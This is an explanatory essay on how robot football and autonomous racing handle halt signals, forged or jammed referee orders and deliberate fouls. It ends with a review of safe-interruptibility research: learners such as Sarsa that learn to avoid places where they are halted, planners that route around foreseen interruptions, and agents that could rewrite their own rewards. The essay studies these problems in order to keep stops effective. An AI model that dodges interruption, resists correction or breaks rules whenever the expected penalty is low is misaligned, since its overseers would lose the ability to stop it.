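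A team that wants to win has a reason to set the threshold for believing a halt signal too high. A false halt stops only the robots that believe it, so their opponents can score, whereas a real halt stops both sides. If a robot misses a real halt, any injuries would mostly be to people outside the team. A less disruptive first response reduces this conflict. For example, a robot could slow down on weak evidence and stop completely once a second signal confirms the first.

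### Forged signals

A robot that stops on weak evidence is also easier to deceive. An opponent that could imitate the halt signal could stop the other team's robots and keep playing. Imitating a start signal can also help the opponent, because the robots that react are penalized. The 2025 rules apply the whole-team penalty for moving early in standby to any response to a false signal, with no exception for a robot that was deliberately tricked.

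The league instead forbids teams and spectators from deliberately confusing the robots with whistle-like sounds. In human football, under The FA's *Law 5 The Referee*, the referee stops the game if a spectator's whistle interferes with play. A similar rule for robots would remove much of what a forger gains from a fake whistle.

Documented cases of forged referee orders in robot sport are hard to find. That is weak evidence that forgery doesn't happen, because the penalty tables don't record why a robot moved early.

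On a network, a digital signature can prove who sent an order, though not whether the referee made the right call. The referee's program signs each message with a secret key, and every robot checks the signature with a matching public key that cannot produce new signatures. A password shared with the teams would not be enough, because any team that could check an order could also forge one. Each message also needs a serial number or a time stamp, or an opponent could record a genuine halt order and send it again later.

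Nobody can sign a whistle in this way, but robots can check it against the state of the game. A goal whistle is doubtful if the ball is in midfield. B-Human's *Change Log 2025* (2025) describes such a check for corner kicks and goal kicks. If the referee awards a corner and the ball is in B-Human's own half, its robots conclude that the opponents will take the kick. A misleading gesture would then conflict with the ball's position. This method also lets robots work out which team takes the kick without looking at the referee, which was the skill the league wanted to test.

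### Loss of contact

Signatures do not help when no message arrives. FIRST's *Einstein Investigation Report* (2012) documents deliberate interference at a championship for school teams, whose human drivers control the robots by wireless for most of a match. In the final rounds, the robots of eight of the twelve teams stopped responding at some point. Somebody near the field had blocked drivers' commands, without forging any, by using a phone to try to join a team's wireless network. Because of a flaw in the equipment, an attempt with the wrong password could cut the robot off from its drivers. FIRST, the organiser, confirmed this as the cause of one failure and judged it likely or plausible for several others.

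Other robots lost contact without any interference. One robot's program got stuck in a loop while resetting a sensor. Unread data from its vision computer then piled up, and after about four seconds it left no room for the drivers' commands, including the command to restart. The robot's radio would still have received a halt signal, but its software could not have read it.

According to FIRST's *FMS Whitepaper*, the field system sends nothing directly to the robots and works through each team's driver station. If the link from that station to the robot fails, neither the team's commands nor an official's order to stop can reach the robot. The communications module that RoboCupJunior requires gives referees their own link to the robot.

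A robot that receives nothing can't tell whether the referee has no new orders or the orders are getting lost. To resolve this, designers can have the referee's program repeat a signed "play on" message, say ten times per second, and make the robot stop if five in a row are missing. At 2 metres per second, the robot would travel one metre before it began to brake. If the network lost one message in a hundred at random, five in a row would go missing about once in ten billion tries. But real failures tend to last longer, and some in 2012 continued to the end of the match.

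If robots stop when they lose contact with the referee, an opponent can stop them by jamming their radio, but if they keep playing, a team can benefit when its robots miss a halt signal. The referee can remove both advantages by stopping the whole match, as the Standard Platform League does with its timeout for widespread connection problems.

Until the referee acts, what a robot should do by default depends on how dangerous it is. A NAO that plays on for a few seconds does little harm, and an assistant can pick it up. Nobody can safely pick up a moving 80-kilogram humanoid like those at the Beijing games. A robot of that size should stop when it loses contact, even if its team sometimes concedes or misses a goal as a result, and officials need a separate way to cut power to its motors in case its software fails to stop it.

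## What does obeying cost, and when does breaking the rules pay?

A competitor who obeys a stop signal can lose time, position or a scoring chance. Organisers can give back lost time fairly easily, but they can rarely restore a position or a chance. A competitor who ignores the signal stands to keep whatever the organisers would not have restored.

### Time and position

The Small Size League stops the match clock whenever neither team may play the ball. According to RoboCup, this happens during halts, stops, ball placement and the preparation for kick-offs and penalty kicks. The league introduced this clock in 2018, when it also cut each half from ten minutes to five. A yellow card lasts two minutes on the same clock, so a team cannot wait out its punishment during a long stoppage.

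Since 2021, play after a foul has resumed from where the ball was, but the robots do not return to where they were. After a halt, teams have up to ten seconds to prepare. At the speed limit of 1.5 metres per second, a defender can drive 15 metres in that time, more than the length of the pitch. If an attacker had got past three defenders, all three may be in front of it again at the restart.

If stoppages come at random, they should spoil about as many attacks for one team as for the other over a long season. A team could therefore accept the rule in advance, even though it might lose a particular match because of it.

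### Paused time in the 2005 desert race

In a race against the clock, a time credit can make up for most of the time lost to a pause. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, held such a race for driverless vehicles in October 2005. It offered 2 million dollars for the fastest vehicle to complete 132 miles of desert in under ten hours. Vehicles started five minutes apart, each followed by a control vehicle whose crew could stop the robot wirelessly. When one robot caught up with another, officials paused the slower one so the faster one could pass it like any other obstacle.

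The winner was Stanley, a converted Volkswagen from Stanford University. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) report in *Stanley* that officials paused it twice at around mile 74 because it was too close to H1ghlander, a slower Carnegie Mellon robot that had started ahead of it. The pauses lasted 2 minutes 45 seconds and 6 minutes 35 seconds, over nine minutes in total. More than an hour later, officials paused H1ghlander and let Stanley pass.

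Those nine minutes could have mattered, since DARPA (2006) put the winning margin at about 11 minutes. On race day, Popular Science's *Live Reports from the 2005 Darpa Grand Challenge* (2005) reported that paused time did not count and that officials were still working out the times after the finish.

DARPA's report to Congress does not spell out this rule, but its figures for another vehicle support it. Officials stopped TerraMax, a large truck, at sunset after about 80 miles and let it finish the next day. DARPA gives its average speed as 10.2 miles per hour, which implies a travel time of

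132 / 10.2 ≈ 12.9 hours

The truck had been operating for more than 24 hours, so the average must leave out the night. DARPA's 2003 rules for its first desert race had already defined a "corrected time" that included credits and penalties.

Stanley's own software received the pause command and changed the car's driving mode, so obeying the stop depended partly on that software. The organisers credited the time Stanley spent paused, so its team had little to gain from ignoring the command. This worked because the vehicles were racing for the lowest time. When cars race for position, organisers cannot easily give back a missed chance to overtake.

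### The yellow flag in Abu Dhabi

The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) held its first race in April 2024, with four driverless cars that differed only in their software. In *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2026), the winning team, from the Technical University of Munich (TUM), describes how its car responds to race control, which acts as the referee. Race control sends digital flags, and the car's software turns each one into instructions, such as a maximum speed, a following distance and whether the car may overtake. The software then discards any planned path that would break race control's speed limit. The car must always react to race control, but its own team may intervene only during testing.

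Six corners into free racing, the leading car, from the Italian team PoliMove, spun on cold tyres and got stuck. Motor Sport's *A2RL* reports that a second car lost its connection at almost the same time and stopped on the main straight. Race control showed a yellow flag. The other two cars then stopped too, because their teams had programmed them not to pass any car under yellow, even a stationary one.

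In fact, they were allowed to pass. The usual ban on overtaking did not apply, because the PoliMove car had stopped and was off the track (A2RL, 2025). The confusion led to a red flag, which ended this first attempt at the race. Getting the cars back to the pit lane and restarting took 45 minutes, and the league cut the race from eight laps to six.

The two cars had stopped because they followed a stricter rule than the one in force. Both made the same mistake, so neither lost a place to the other. If only one had stopped, the other could have passed both it and the stranded leader to take first place. A team can therefore lose by stopping when it doesn't have to, so it needs to know exactly what a signal forbids.

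After the restart, the new leader, from the Italian team Unimore, stopped suddenly at a hairpin. With no yellow flag this time, TUM's car passed it and won. Hoffmann and colleagues present this as a successful overtake on the inside and credit their models of tyre temperature and grip with getting the car close enough. Motor Sport's account gives more weight to Unimore's stop.

A2RL says it has since worked through hundreds of scenarios with the teams. At its second race, in November 2025, the leader hit a car that had stopped in a corner. DRIVEN Car Guide's *World’s largest autonomous race takes place in Abu Dhabi* reports that the race resumed after a yellow flag and that four cars finished.

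A yellow flag now limits every car to 80 kilometres per hour, according to *Mission Performance* (2026), which describes software for the same league. If all the cars slow down at the same moment, the distances between them stay the same and nobody loses a lead. But suppose they are driving at 200 kilometres per hour and one car slows down a second after the others. It gains

(200 − 80) / 3.6 ≈ 33 metres

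Even when an order to slow down treats all the cars equally, a driver can gain by obeying it late, unless race control checks when each car slowed down and takes back the gain.

### When a foul pays

Suppose that a team cares only about the result. A foul pays when

G > p × C

where G is the gain from the foul, p is the probability that the referee detects it, and C is the cost of the penalty. All the gains and costs must be in the same unit, such as goals.

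In the Small Size League, every third foul brings a yellow card, and the team then plays one robot short for two minutes. Suppose this costs 0.3 goals on average and the referee detects 80 percent of fouls. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much the cost depends on the situation:

| Situation | Expected cost of one more foul |
|---|---|
| Average over many fouls | 0.8 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.08 goals |
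| Two fouls already counted | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 goals |
| Two already counted, 30 seconds of play left | 0.8 × 0.3 × 30 / 120 = 0.06 goals |

A foul that gains 0.15 goals is worthwhile on average, but not when the team already has two fouls on its count. It becomes worthwhile again near the end, because the match finishes before most of the punishment takes effect. The last row assumes no overtime.

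The figure of 0.24 can also be too high. Suppose a team with two fouls is certain to commit another by accident, and the referee will detect it. The team will get a card either way. A deliberate foul now brings the card sooner, and the accidental foul then counts as the first of the next three. A first foul brings no card, but it still hurts the team because fewer later accidents are then needed to bring one.

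Some fouls have a more immediate consequence, such as the free kick that follows a long dribble. If a free kick is worth 0.05 goals, the average loss from this foul rises to 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.05), or 0.12 goals.

Goals are also an imperfect measure, because a knockout match depends on who wins and not on the margin. A team that is one goal down with a minute left loses little by conceding a second, so it may accept a penalty that would be too harmful at 0–0.

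### Removing the gain

Rules can also discourage fouls by cancelling what a team gains from them. In the Small Size League, a goal does not count if, in the two seconds before it, the scoring team crashed into an opponent, kicked the ball too fast or touched it in the opponents' defence area.

Suppose that a striker has a 20 percent chance of scoring with a legal kick and a 50 percent chance with one above the speed limit. If cards were the only deterrent, the illegal kick would pay, because the extra 0.3 goals is more than even the 0.24 that a third foul costs. But if the referee cancels the goal whenever they detect the foul, the illegal kick produces only

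0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 goals

The legal kick produces 0.2, so the illegal one is the worse choice even before the team considers a card.

Two seconds should be long enough for the rule to cover nearly every direct shot that breaks the speed limit. A ball moving faster than the limit of 6.5 metres per second would travel more than 13 metres in that time if it did not slow down, and the pitch is only 12 metres long. The rule does not cover a crash that opens up space for a goal three seconds later, so the league still needs cards for that.

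In a simulated match, the referee program can also enforce an order directly. RoboCup Soccer Simulator's *Overview* describes a league in which programs play on a shared server. If defenders are within 9.15 metres of the ball at a free kick, the server moves them back to that distance. If a player is still in the opponents' half five seconds after a goal, the server moves it to a random position in its own half. A player therefore gains nothing by refusing to move in either case.

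### Stalling

Pausing the clock removes the most common reason for stalling, because a winning Small Size team cannot use up match time by delaying a restart. It could still waste time while the ball is in play, but in the top division the game controller stops play after five seconds without progress, and keeping the ball in the defence area for longer than that is a foul.

In human football, the clock keeps running, so rule-makers have to punish delays. IFAB's *Laws of the Game 2026/27* (2026) lets referees start a five-second countdown when a team deliberately delays a throw-in or goal kick. If the team runs out of time, its opponents get the throw-in, or a corner kick if the delay was at a goal kick. A substituted player has ten seconds to leave the pitch. If they take longer, the substitute cannot come on until the first stoppage after a minute of play.

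Injuries are more difficult, because a referee cannot easily tell a real one from a fake. Under the IFAB rules, an outfield player whose injury stops play must usually stay off the field for a minute after the restart. Faking an injury therefore leaves a team a player short, but the rule also penalizes a team whose player is really hurt. It exempts players injured by an opponent who received a card for the offense. It also exempts goalkeepers, so a team can still stall if its goalkeeper fakes an injury, and IFAB is running trials on delays caused by goalkeeper injuries.

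In the simulation league, a goalkeeper can stall by repeatedly kicking the ball and catching it again, which lets it move the ball safely anywhere in the penalty area. The league left this to a human referee, who can stop play and give the opponents a free kick.

### Provoked fouls

A stoppage can also help a team regroup or replace a damaged robot. Small Size teams can ask for a halt to substitute robots, but the halt begins only once play has stopped, so it cannot break up an attack. The team must then take at least one robot off. Each team can make five substitutions per half without penalty, and since 2024 any further substitution has been a foul that gives the opponents a corner kick.

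A team may instead try to make its opponents commit a foul. The league blames a crash on the faster robot, so a team has a reason to put a slow robot in an opponent's way. Suppose a defender moves at 0.5 metres per second across the path of an attacker driving at 2.5. If the attacker drives straight into it, the closing speed is 2.5 metres per second, above the limit of 1.5, and the attacker's team gets the foul. If the attacker brakes, the defender has slowed the attack without any contact.

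RoboCup's Small Size League does not list this trick among its examples of unsporting behaviour, though the referee can punish unlisted conduct. The simulation league does tell its human referees to act against players who intentionally block others. According to its manual, such fouls are hard to judge automatically because they depend on the players' intentions.

Ball placement offers a smaller opportunity. The other team's robots must stay clear of a line that moves with the ball, so a roundabout route could sweep the line across several of them. The gain is small because the robots have two seconds to get clear and only one foul counts per placement.

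### Asking for a stop

A team in trouble can also ask for a stop openly. Each team gets four timeouts per match, with a total of five minutes. These bring no penalty, but a team can take them only when play has already stopped. To stop a match in progress, a team has to use the emergency stop and accept a yellow card. The league introduced the emergency stop in 2021 and extended it to the lower division in 2023.

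Requesting a stop is nearly useless for escaping a dangerous attack because the stop takes effect only after ten seconds. A ball at the speed limit crosses the pitch in about two seconds, so the opponents will usually have scored or lost the ball by then. The request makes more sense after a software crash that leaves a team's robots standing still. Using the numbers above, the team loses 0.35 goals from the card and the free kick. This figure isn't reduced for the chance of escaping detection, because the team has reported itself. The request is worthwhile if the team would otherwise expect to lose more than that before its next chance to repair the software.

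The opponents do not get this free kick if the ball goes out before the ten seconds are up. However, a team that makes the request and then kicks the ball off the pitch still gives the opponents a free kick for putting it out, so it gains little beyond an earlier stop and some choice over where play restarts.

The RoboCup Small Size League renamed the emergency stop "forced timeout" for 2026. The new name fits the rule better, because its main purpose is to let a team deal with its own technical problems. Penalizing the stop with a card may lead a team to let a robot go on damaging itself. That penalty may be acceptable when only the team's own equipment is at risk, but it would be a bad way to handle danger to people. In that case, the referee can halt play without giving either team a card.

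### Letting the opponents choose

A penalty can also help the team that receives it. Suppose yellow is attacking when blue gets a card. If blue misses the ten-second limit for taking a robot off, the referee stops play, and both teams may go for the ball at the restart. Blue could therefore end yellow's attack by leaving its robot on the field, without any further penalty under the current rules.

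The league addresses this with the advantage choice, which it brought back in 2022. Yellow's software can tell the game controller to extend blue's time limit for as long as yellow likes. Meanwhile, blue keeps its extra defender but cannot score. Yellow must decide whether continuing its attack against a full-strength defence is worth more than a stoppage followed by two minutes against a weaker team.

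In human football, the referee makes a similar decision when they let play continue after a foul. Letting the fouled team decide makes sense here, because its software can estimate the team's chance of scoring. It also means the offender cannot count on a stoppage.

### Fouls detected by chance

The deterrence condition is easiest to apply in simulated football, where the probability of detection can be a server setting. In the RoboCup simulator, a player can mark a tackle as a deliberate foul, so the server does not have to infer the player's intention. A marked tackle has a better chance of winning the ball, but the referee detects the foul at random, with a default probability of 0.5.

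The Japanese team HELIOS published a sample team called agent2d, which many other teams have used as a starting point. Under its tackling code, a player commits a deliberate foul only if the foul is more likely to succeed than a clean tackle, the player has no card yet, and the ball is outside the player's own penalty area.

These conditions fit the theory well. A player stays on the field after a first yellow card but is sent off after a second. A foul in the player's own penalty area could give the opponents a penalty kick. The code is evidence that developers treat some fouls as a legitimate option when the expected penalty is low, but it does not show how many matches this has affected.

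### Does a fine become a price?

The deterrence condition assumes that a penalty changes only what a rule-breaker stands to lose. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini challenged this in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. The researchers counted late arrivals for 20 weeks. In the fifth week, six centres began fining parents 10 shekels for being at least ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

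Late arrivals at the six centres nearly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine in week 17. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting until the fine made the extra care a service they could buy. Or they may not have known what would happen if they were often late, and learned from the fine that the consequences were mild. The experiment cannot fully distinguish between these explanations.

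The fine was also small compared with the monthly fee of about 1,400 shekels, and a much larger fine might have reduced lateness. The study therefore shows that introducing a weak penalty can make behaviour worse, not that penalties fail in general. The simple condition cannot explain this result unless what parents felt or believed also changed.

Evidence from sport is more favourable to deterrence. In *Crime on the Court* (1984), Robert McCormick and Robert Tollison compared college basketball games in the Atlantic Coast Conference tournament before and after the number of referees rose from two to three. They estimated that the third referee reduced fouls by 34 percent, which suggests that players foul less when they are more likely to be caught. Hutchinson and Yates published a correction to the study in 2007, so that figure deserves little weight. The data also cover only called fouls,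 and a third referee catches some that two would have missed, which could hide part of any deterrent effect. Other changes in the game between the two periods could also have affected the count.

The day-care effect, in which a fine displaces guilt, cannot occur in a robot, because a robot has no guilt. If its software weighs penalties against gains, it treats breaking a rule as a trade-off from the start. The effect could still occur among the programmers. When the Small Size League introduced a card for every third foul in 2019, it also told teams that two fouls would normally bring no card. Comparing foul counts before and after the change would not show whether this encouraged fouls, because the league rewrote its rulebook at the same time and began to count other things as fouls, such as robots tipping over.

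However, the league's rules let the referee show a card at once for a severe or repeated foul, whatever the team's count, so teams cannot rely on a fixed penalty. In the example above, a team that expects an immediate card for a deliberate foul faces a loss of 0.24 goals per foul from the first one onward, three times the average under the normal count.

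## Can a learning agent be made indifferent to being interrupted?

A robot that learns by trial and error may start to avoid places where the referee often halts play, without being programmed to. It may also learn to seek halts if they tend to come before something good. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) shows that one common learning rule, Q-learning, avoids both effects in the long run, and that another, Sarsa, needs only a small change to do the same.

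"Safely Interruptible Agents" opens with the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The builders still want the robot to fetch boxes, but the interruptions make going outside less rewarding and give it more reason to stay indoors. The reward function is correct, but the interruptions have changed the task the robot is learning.

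### Overruling the agent

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, not as an event in its surroundings. The robot's software has a learned policy, π, and a fixed interruption policy, π_INT, such as "brake". A switch in the software chooses between them at every step:

probability of action a = θ × I × π_INT(a) + (1 − θ × I) × π(a)

The number I is between 0 and 1 and depends on what has happened so far. It could be 1 when a signed halt message has arrived and 0 otherwise. θ is the probability that the robot complies once the signal has arrived, not how often the referee calls a halt.

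While θ is below 1, the robot sometimes ignores a genuine halt. This is deliberate, because a robot that always stopped on a particular square would never learn the value of playing on from there, and so could not learn the policy that would be best without halts. The scheme therefore starts with a low θ and raises it towards 1 during training.

The increase has to be slow enough to leave room for exploration, in which the robot picks an action at random with a small probability ε. Orseau and Armstrong prove that the following schedule works, where n counts the robot's visits to a given state and c and c′ are constants above 0 and no greater than 1:

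ε = c / √n and θ = 1 − c′ / √n

On visit n, the robot then tries any particular one of its m actions with a probability of at least

(1 / m) × (c / √n) × (c′ / √n) = cc′ / (m × n)

The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the robot never permanently stops trying any action. If ε and 1 − θ each shrank in proportion to 1/n, their product would shrink as 1/n², and the sum of those products would be finite. The robot might then give up on a good action after a few unlucky attempts.

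With c′ at 1, the robot ignores one halt in ten on its hundredth visit to a state and one in a hundred on its ten-thousandth. Another permitted schedule sets θ to 1 − c′ / log t, where t is the total number of steps. After a million steps, that robot would still ignore about 7 percent of halts. This would be unacceptable in an 80-kilogram humanoid but is harmless in a simulator. Builders can train there and set θ to 1 on the real robot, although the guarantee would then not cover anything the robot learns on the pitch.

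The referee sees the robot obey the stop, but the learned policy plays no part in stopping it. Braking this way shows that the switch works, but not what the learned policy would have done.

### The definition

To test whether interruptions have distorted the learning, imagine that they end for good at time t. The robot keeps everything it has learned and plays on from its current situation. Its expected return from there can be compared with that of the best possible policy in the same situation. A learner is safely interruptible if the difference disappears in the long run:

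V(best policy) − V(learned policy) → 0 as t → ∞

V is the expected return from time t onwards without further interruptions. For every rule about when to interrupt and every interruption policy, the condition must hold under some schedule that raises θ to 1. The strong version requires the difference itself to go to zero with probability one, while the weak version requires this only of its average over time.

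The benchmark is the policy that would be best without interruptions. The policy that earns the most with the referee present can be different, and Orseau and Armstrong prove that it is not safely interruptible in general. In their example, the discount rate is 0.5, and an agent can stay put for a reward of 0.9 per step or move on for a reward of 1. If it moves on, an interruption may override its next action, which then earns nothing.

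Without interruptions, moving on is worth 2 and staying put is worth 1.8. If the switch overrules the agent at least half the time, moving on is worth at most 1.75. An agent that takes this into account stays put forever. It is never interrupted again, so nothing prompts it to reconsider, and it earns 0.2 less than it could if the interruptions stopped.

A team that only wants to win would choose the agent that accounts for being halted, because that agent scores more in games where the referee can call halts.

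### Two learning rules and a repair

With a learning rate α, which sets how far each new experience moves an estimate, the Q-learning update given earlier becomes

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Sarsa, a well-known on-policy method, differs in one term:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

Here a′ is the action that the agent carries out in the next state, s′.

Q-learning and Sarsa both update the entry for the action the robot carried out, so if the switch replaces "shoot" with "brake", they update the entry for "brake". To value the move that led to the halt, Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the new position, even if the switch prevented that action, while Sarsa uses the value of braking.

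Suppose that a goal is worth 10 and the discount rate is 0.9. A short route takes the robot onto square X with its first move and into the goal with its second. On X, the referee holds the robot half the time, which ends the attempt with no reward. A longer route takes four moves and avoids X. Without halts, the routes are worth

short: 0.9 × 10 = 9

long: 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29

Q-learning settles on these values despite the halts, because the best action on X is still to move forward, which is worth 10. It keeps to the short route. Sarsa averages over what the robot did on X:

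0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 0) = 4.5

Sarsa therefore learns to avoid the referee by switching to the long route. It would do the same for any chance of a halt above 19 percent, because at 19 percent the short route is worth 9 × 0.81 = 7.29, the same as the long route.

For example, suppose the current estimate for moving onto X is 9, the learning rate is 0.1, and the referee holds the robot. Q-learning's new estimate is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 10, which is still 9. Sarsa's estimate falls to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0, or 8.1.

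Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by drawing the next action in its update from the learned policy. In their version, Safe-Sarsa, the robot still brakes, but the action used in the update is nearly always "forward" once the robot has learned that forward leads to the goal.

| Rule | Next action it uses when the referee holds the robot on X | Value of short route | Value of long route |
|---|---|---|---|
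| Q-learning | Forward, the best available | 9 | 7.29 |
| Sarsa | Stay, the action carried out | 4.5 | 7.29 |
| Safe-Sarsa | A draw from the learned policy, nearly always forward | 9 in the long run | 7.29 in the long run |

Given enough exploration, Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa are safely interruptible in the strong sense. Sarsa does not meet even the weak version.

Indifference lowers the robot's average reward in this example. With the referee present, the short route earns only 4.5 on average, so the Q-learning robot earns 2.79 less per attempt than it would by avoiding X. Whether indifference is still desirable depends on why the referee calls the halts. Avoiding X distorts the robot's play for no good reason if spectators just happen to wander past it. But if robots on X tend to hit people, a learner that disregards halts also disregards evidence that its behavior is dangerous.

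Some researchers want robots to learn from interventions. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a method called RLIF, which gives a negative reward when a human intervention begins. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies learners that try to avoid emergency stops. Learning from interventions makes sense when a teacher steps in because the robot has made a mistake. But a referee also halts play for reasons unrelated to the robot, so a robot footballer should learn from only some stoppages. Its builders could penalize fouls in the reward and let the switch handle the other halts.

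### When an official cuts the power

The result for Q-learning depends on the robot recording the action it actually took. Suppose an official stops the robot on X by cutting power to its motors, and its software doesn't detect this. The software chooses "forward", the robot stays where it is, and the learner records that moving forward earned nothing. If this happens half the time, the estimate for "forward" on X falls to 5. Q-learning then values the short route at 4.5, as Sarsa does, and learns to avoid the referee.

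An enforced stop of this kind is part of the robot's environment, which the 2016 scheme was designed to prevent. It follows from the update rule that officials who can cut a learning robot's power should also send its software a message that it has been overruled, so that it can record "stay".

The reward can undo the guarantee in the same way. The example assumes a robot that ignored the halt on X could still score. If the referee disallows goals scored after a halt, and the robot's state includes whether a halt is in force, then moving forward under a halt is worth nothing, and Q-learning arrives at 4.5 again. Q-learning still meets the definition, because it has found the best policy for an environment in which halts cancel goals. But that policy avoids the referee.

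### What the guarantee leaves out

*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the result as specific to certain algorithms and valid only in the limit. The result does not guarantee that the distortion will be gone by any particular time. A fully compliant robot has a one in eight chance of being held on all of its first three visits to X. If that happens, it will have no experience of scoring from there and may prefer the long route for some time.

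The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa also assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and learning rates that shrink neither too fast nor too slowly. Positions on a real pitch vary continuously, so builders usually replace the table of estimates with a neural network. These proofs do not apply to such networks.

Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether their approach would work for methods that adjust the policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action. One widely used method of this type, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which predicts the return. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) adapts PPO for simulated drones that a pilot or safety system sometimes takes over. During a takeover, the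 actor does not learn from the actions it proposed, because the drone didn't carry them out. The critic still learns from everything that happens.

This makes the critic's predictions include the effects of takeovers, as Sarsa's do. The actor's moves before a takeover are judged partly by those predictions, so the actor could presumably still learn to avoid places where takeovers are common. This avoidance could not have shown up in training, because each takeover began at a random time regardless of what the drone was doing.

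A learner that ignores overruled steps also gets less practice. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) shows mathematically that steps on which an intervention fully replaces the agent's action provide no learning signal for the policy. The policy can then remain unreliable in the states that often trigger interventions. For example, a robot that the referee always stops near the touchline would not learn to play there.

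A robot footballer must also restart after a halt, and Conrad and colleagues found in drones that this can go wrong even if the halt was safe. Their drones have a memory that keeps updating while somebody else is steering. When the researchers gave an uninterrupted drone the memory of an interrupted one, its collision rate rose by 4.6 percent, although its position was the same. The researchers also compared matched pairs of interrupted and uninterrupted flights. The share of pairs in which only the interrupted drone collided fell from 15 percent to between 4 and 6 percent when the networks received a signal showing when they had been overruled.

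Orseau and Armstrong note that an agent that knows an interruption is scheduled should prepare for it, so that the stop does as little damage as possible. For example, a robot that plays as if half-time will never arrive might start a long attack with two seconds left. They suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### Agents that plan ahead

Yudkowsky (2017) objects in *Interruptibility* that the method changes only what happens after an interruption occurs, so it does not help with an agent that foresees one. In the example, a planner that knows the map and knows that the referee holds robots on X half the time can calculate, before it moves, that the route through X has a value of 4.5 and the long route 7.29. It therefore takes the long route on its first attempt, before there has been any interruption for a learning rule to handle.

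The 2016 results cover one kind of planner, an idealised agent that no real computer could run. It goes through a list of all computable deterministic environments, finds the first that fits its experience, and follows the best plan for that one. Orseau and Armstrong prove that it can be made safely interruptible in the weak sense. However, its model of the world leaves out the switch, and it plans as if it will always carry out its own choices. A planner that included the switch would be the agent from their counterexample, which stays put to avoid being overruled.

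In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) similarly criticizes the 2016 approach, arguing that it works only if the states the agent considers leave out the agent itself and the shutdown signals. Hudson instead defines when a goal is interruptible, even for an agent that knows about both. Among other things, the possibility that somebody cuts an action short must never change which actions are best.

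Hudson proves that only goals that disregard consequences can meet this condition if every action available to the agent has a close substitute that makes an interruption more likely but otherwise differs little. An agent that cares where the ball ends up will normally prefer one of the two actions, because being interrupted usually leads to a better or worse position than carrying on. An agent whose goal depends only on the current situation and the chosen action has no such preference.

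Hudson's solution is to build the consequences into the score for choosing an action. The designers first work out how much each action would earn if the agent could refuse every interruption at no cost. They then reward the agent with that amount at the moment it chooses, plus a small bonus for accepting interruptions. The agent looks no further than this reward. With a bonus of 0.1, the example gives:

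| Choice | Reward |
|---|---|
| Short route, accept halts | 9.1 |
| Short route, refuse halts | 9 |
| Long route, accept halts | 7.39 |
| Long route, refuse halts | 7.29 |

The agent takes the short route and lets the referee stop it. Like a Q-learning agent, it judges each route by the reward it would get if nobody intervened, but here the designers have built that rule into its goal, so it keeps judging routes this way even when it knows about the referee. The designers need good estimates of that reward, which are much harder to get in a football match than on a small grid.

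*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves an impossibility result about the five criteria for accepting correction in the 2015 work by Soares and colleagues that posed the shutdown problem. No single reward can make an agent that maximises its discounted total meet all five in every environment of a certain class. In these environments, the agent can switch itself off, replace its future rewards with a high constant, or enter catastrophic states that still give reward. Nayebi instead uses several objectives in a strict order of priority. The result does not apply to Hudson's agents, because they do not add up future rewards. A robot footballer normally has no way to rewrite its rewards, so the result is less relevant to it than Hudson's theorem.

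### Learning from another agent's interruptions

When several agents learn together, interrupting one can change what another learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Adam sometimes takes control and brakes, which slows both cars. Bob's car is never interrupted, but it learns to tailgate because Adam is afraid to brake when it is very close.

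The 2016 definition is hard to apply here because it compares the learner with the best policy. What is best for one agent depends on what the others do, and several agents learning at once may never settle. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility in terms of individual updates. It has two conditions:

- For some schedule that raises θ to 1, the agents keep trying every combination of actions in every state.
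- Given the state, the action and all the agents' current estimates, the probabilities for an agent's next estimate do not depend on θ.

Under this definition, interruptions may affect which experiences an agent has, but not what it learns from any particular one.

Whether agents meet the definition depends on what they record. A joint-action learner keeps a separate estimate for each combination of all agents' actions at one step, so it can distinguish "I shot and the defender blocked" from "I shot and the defender stood still". Halting the defender makes the second combination more common but doesn't change its result. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that joint-action learners using Q-learning meet the definition if they explore enough.

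An independent learner records only "I shot" and averages over whatever the others did, including what they did because somebody had interrupted them. In the proof that such learners fail, agents A and B each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. B currently prefers 1, and its interruption policy also plays 1. If A plays 0, they match only if B explores, happens to pick 0, and is not overruled. The probability is

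(ε / 2) × (1 − θ)

With ε at 0.2, A earns the point 10 percent of the time without interruptions and 1 percent when θ is 0.9. A's estimate for playing 0 therefore depends on how often B is interrupted.

Recording joint actions quickly becomes impractical as agents are added. If ten robots on a pitch have ten actions each, a joint-action learner needs ten billion estimates per state, while an independent learner needs ten. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead have independent learners discard every step on which any agent was overruled. In the matching game, A earns its point on 10 percent of the remaining steps, just as it would without interruptions.

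For this to work, each learner has to know when any of them has been interrupted. RoboCup's Small Size League already broadcasts halts to both teams, but it does not announce when a team's own safety software stops a robot, so opponents would have to guess which steps to discard.

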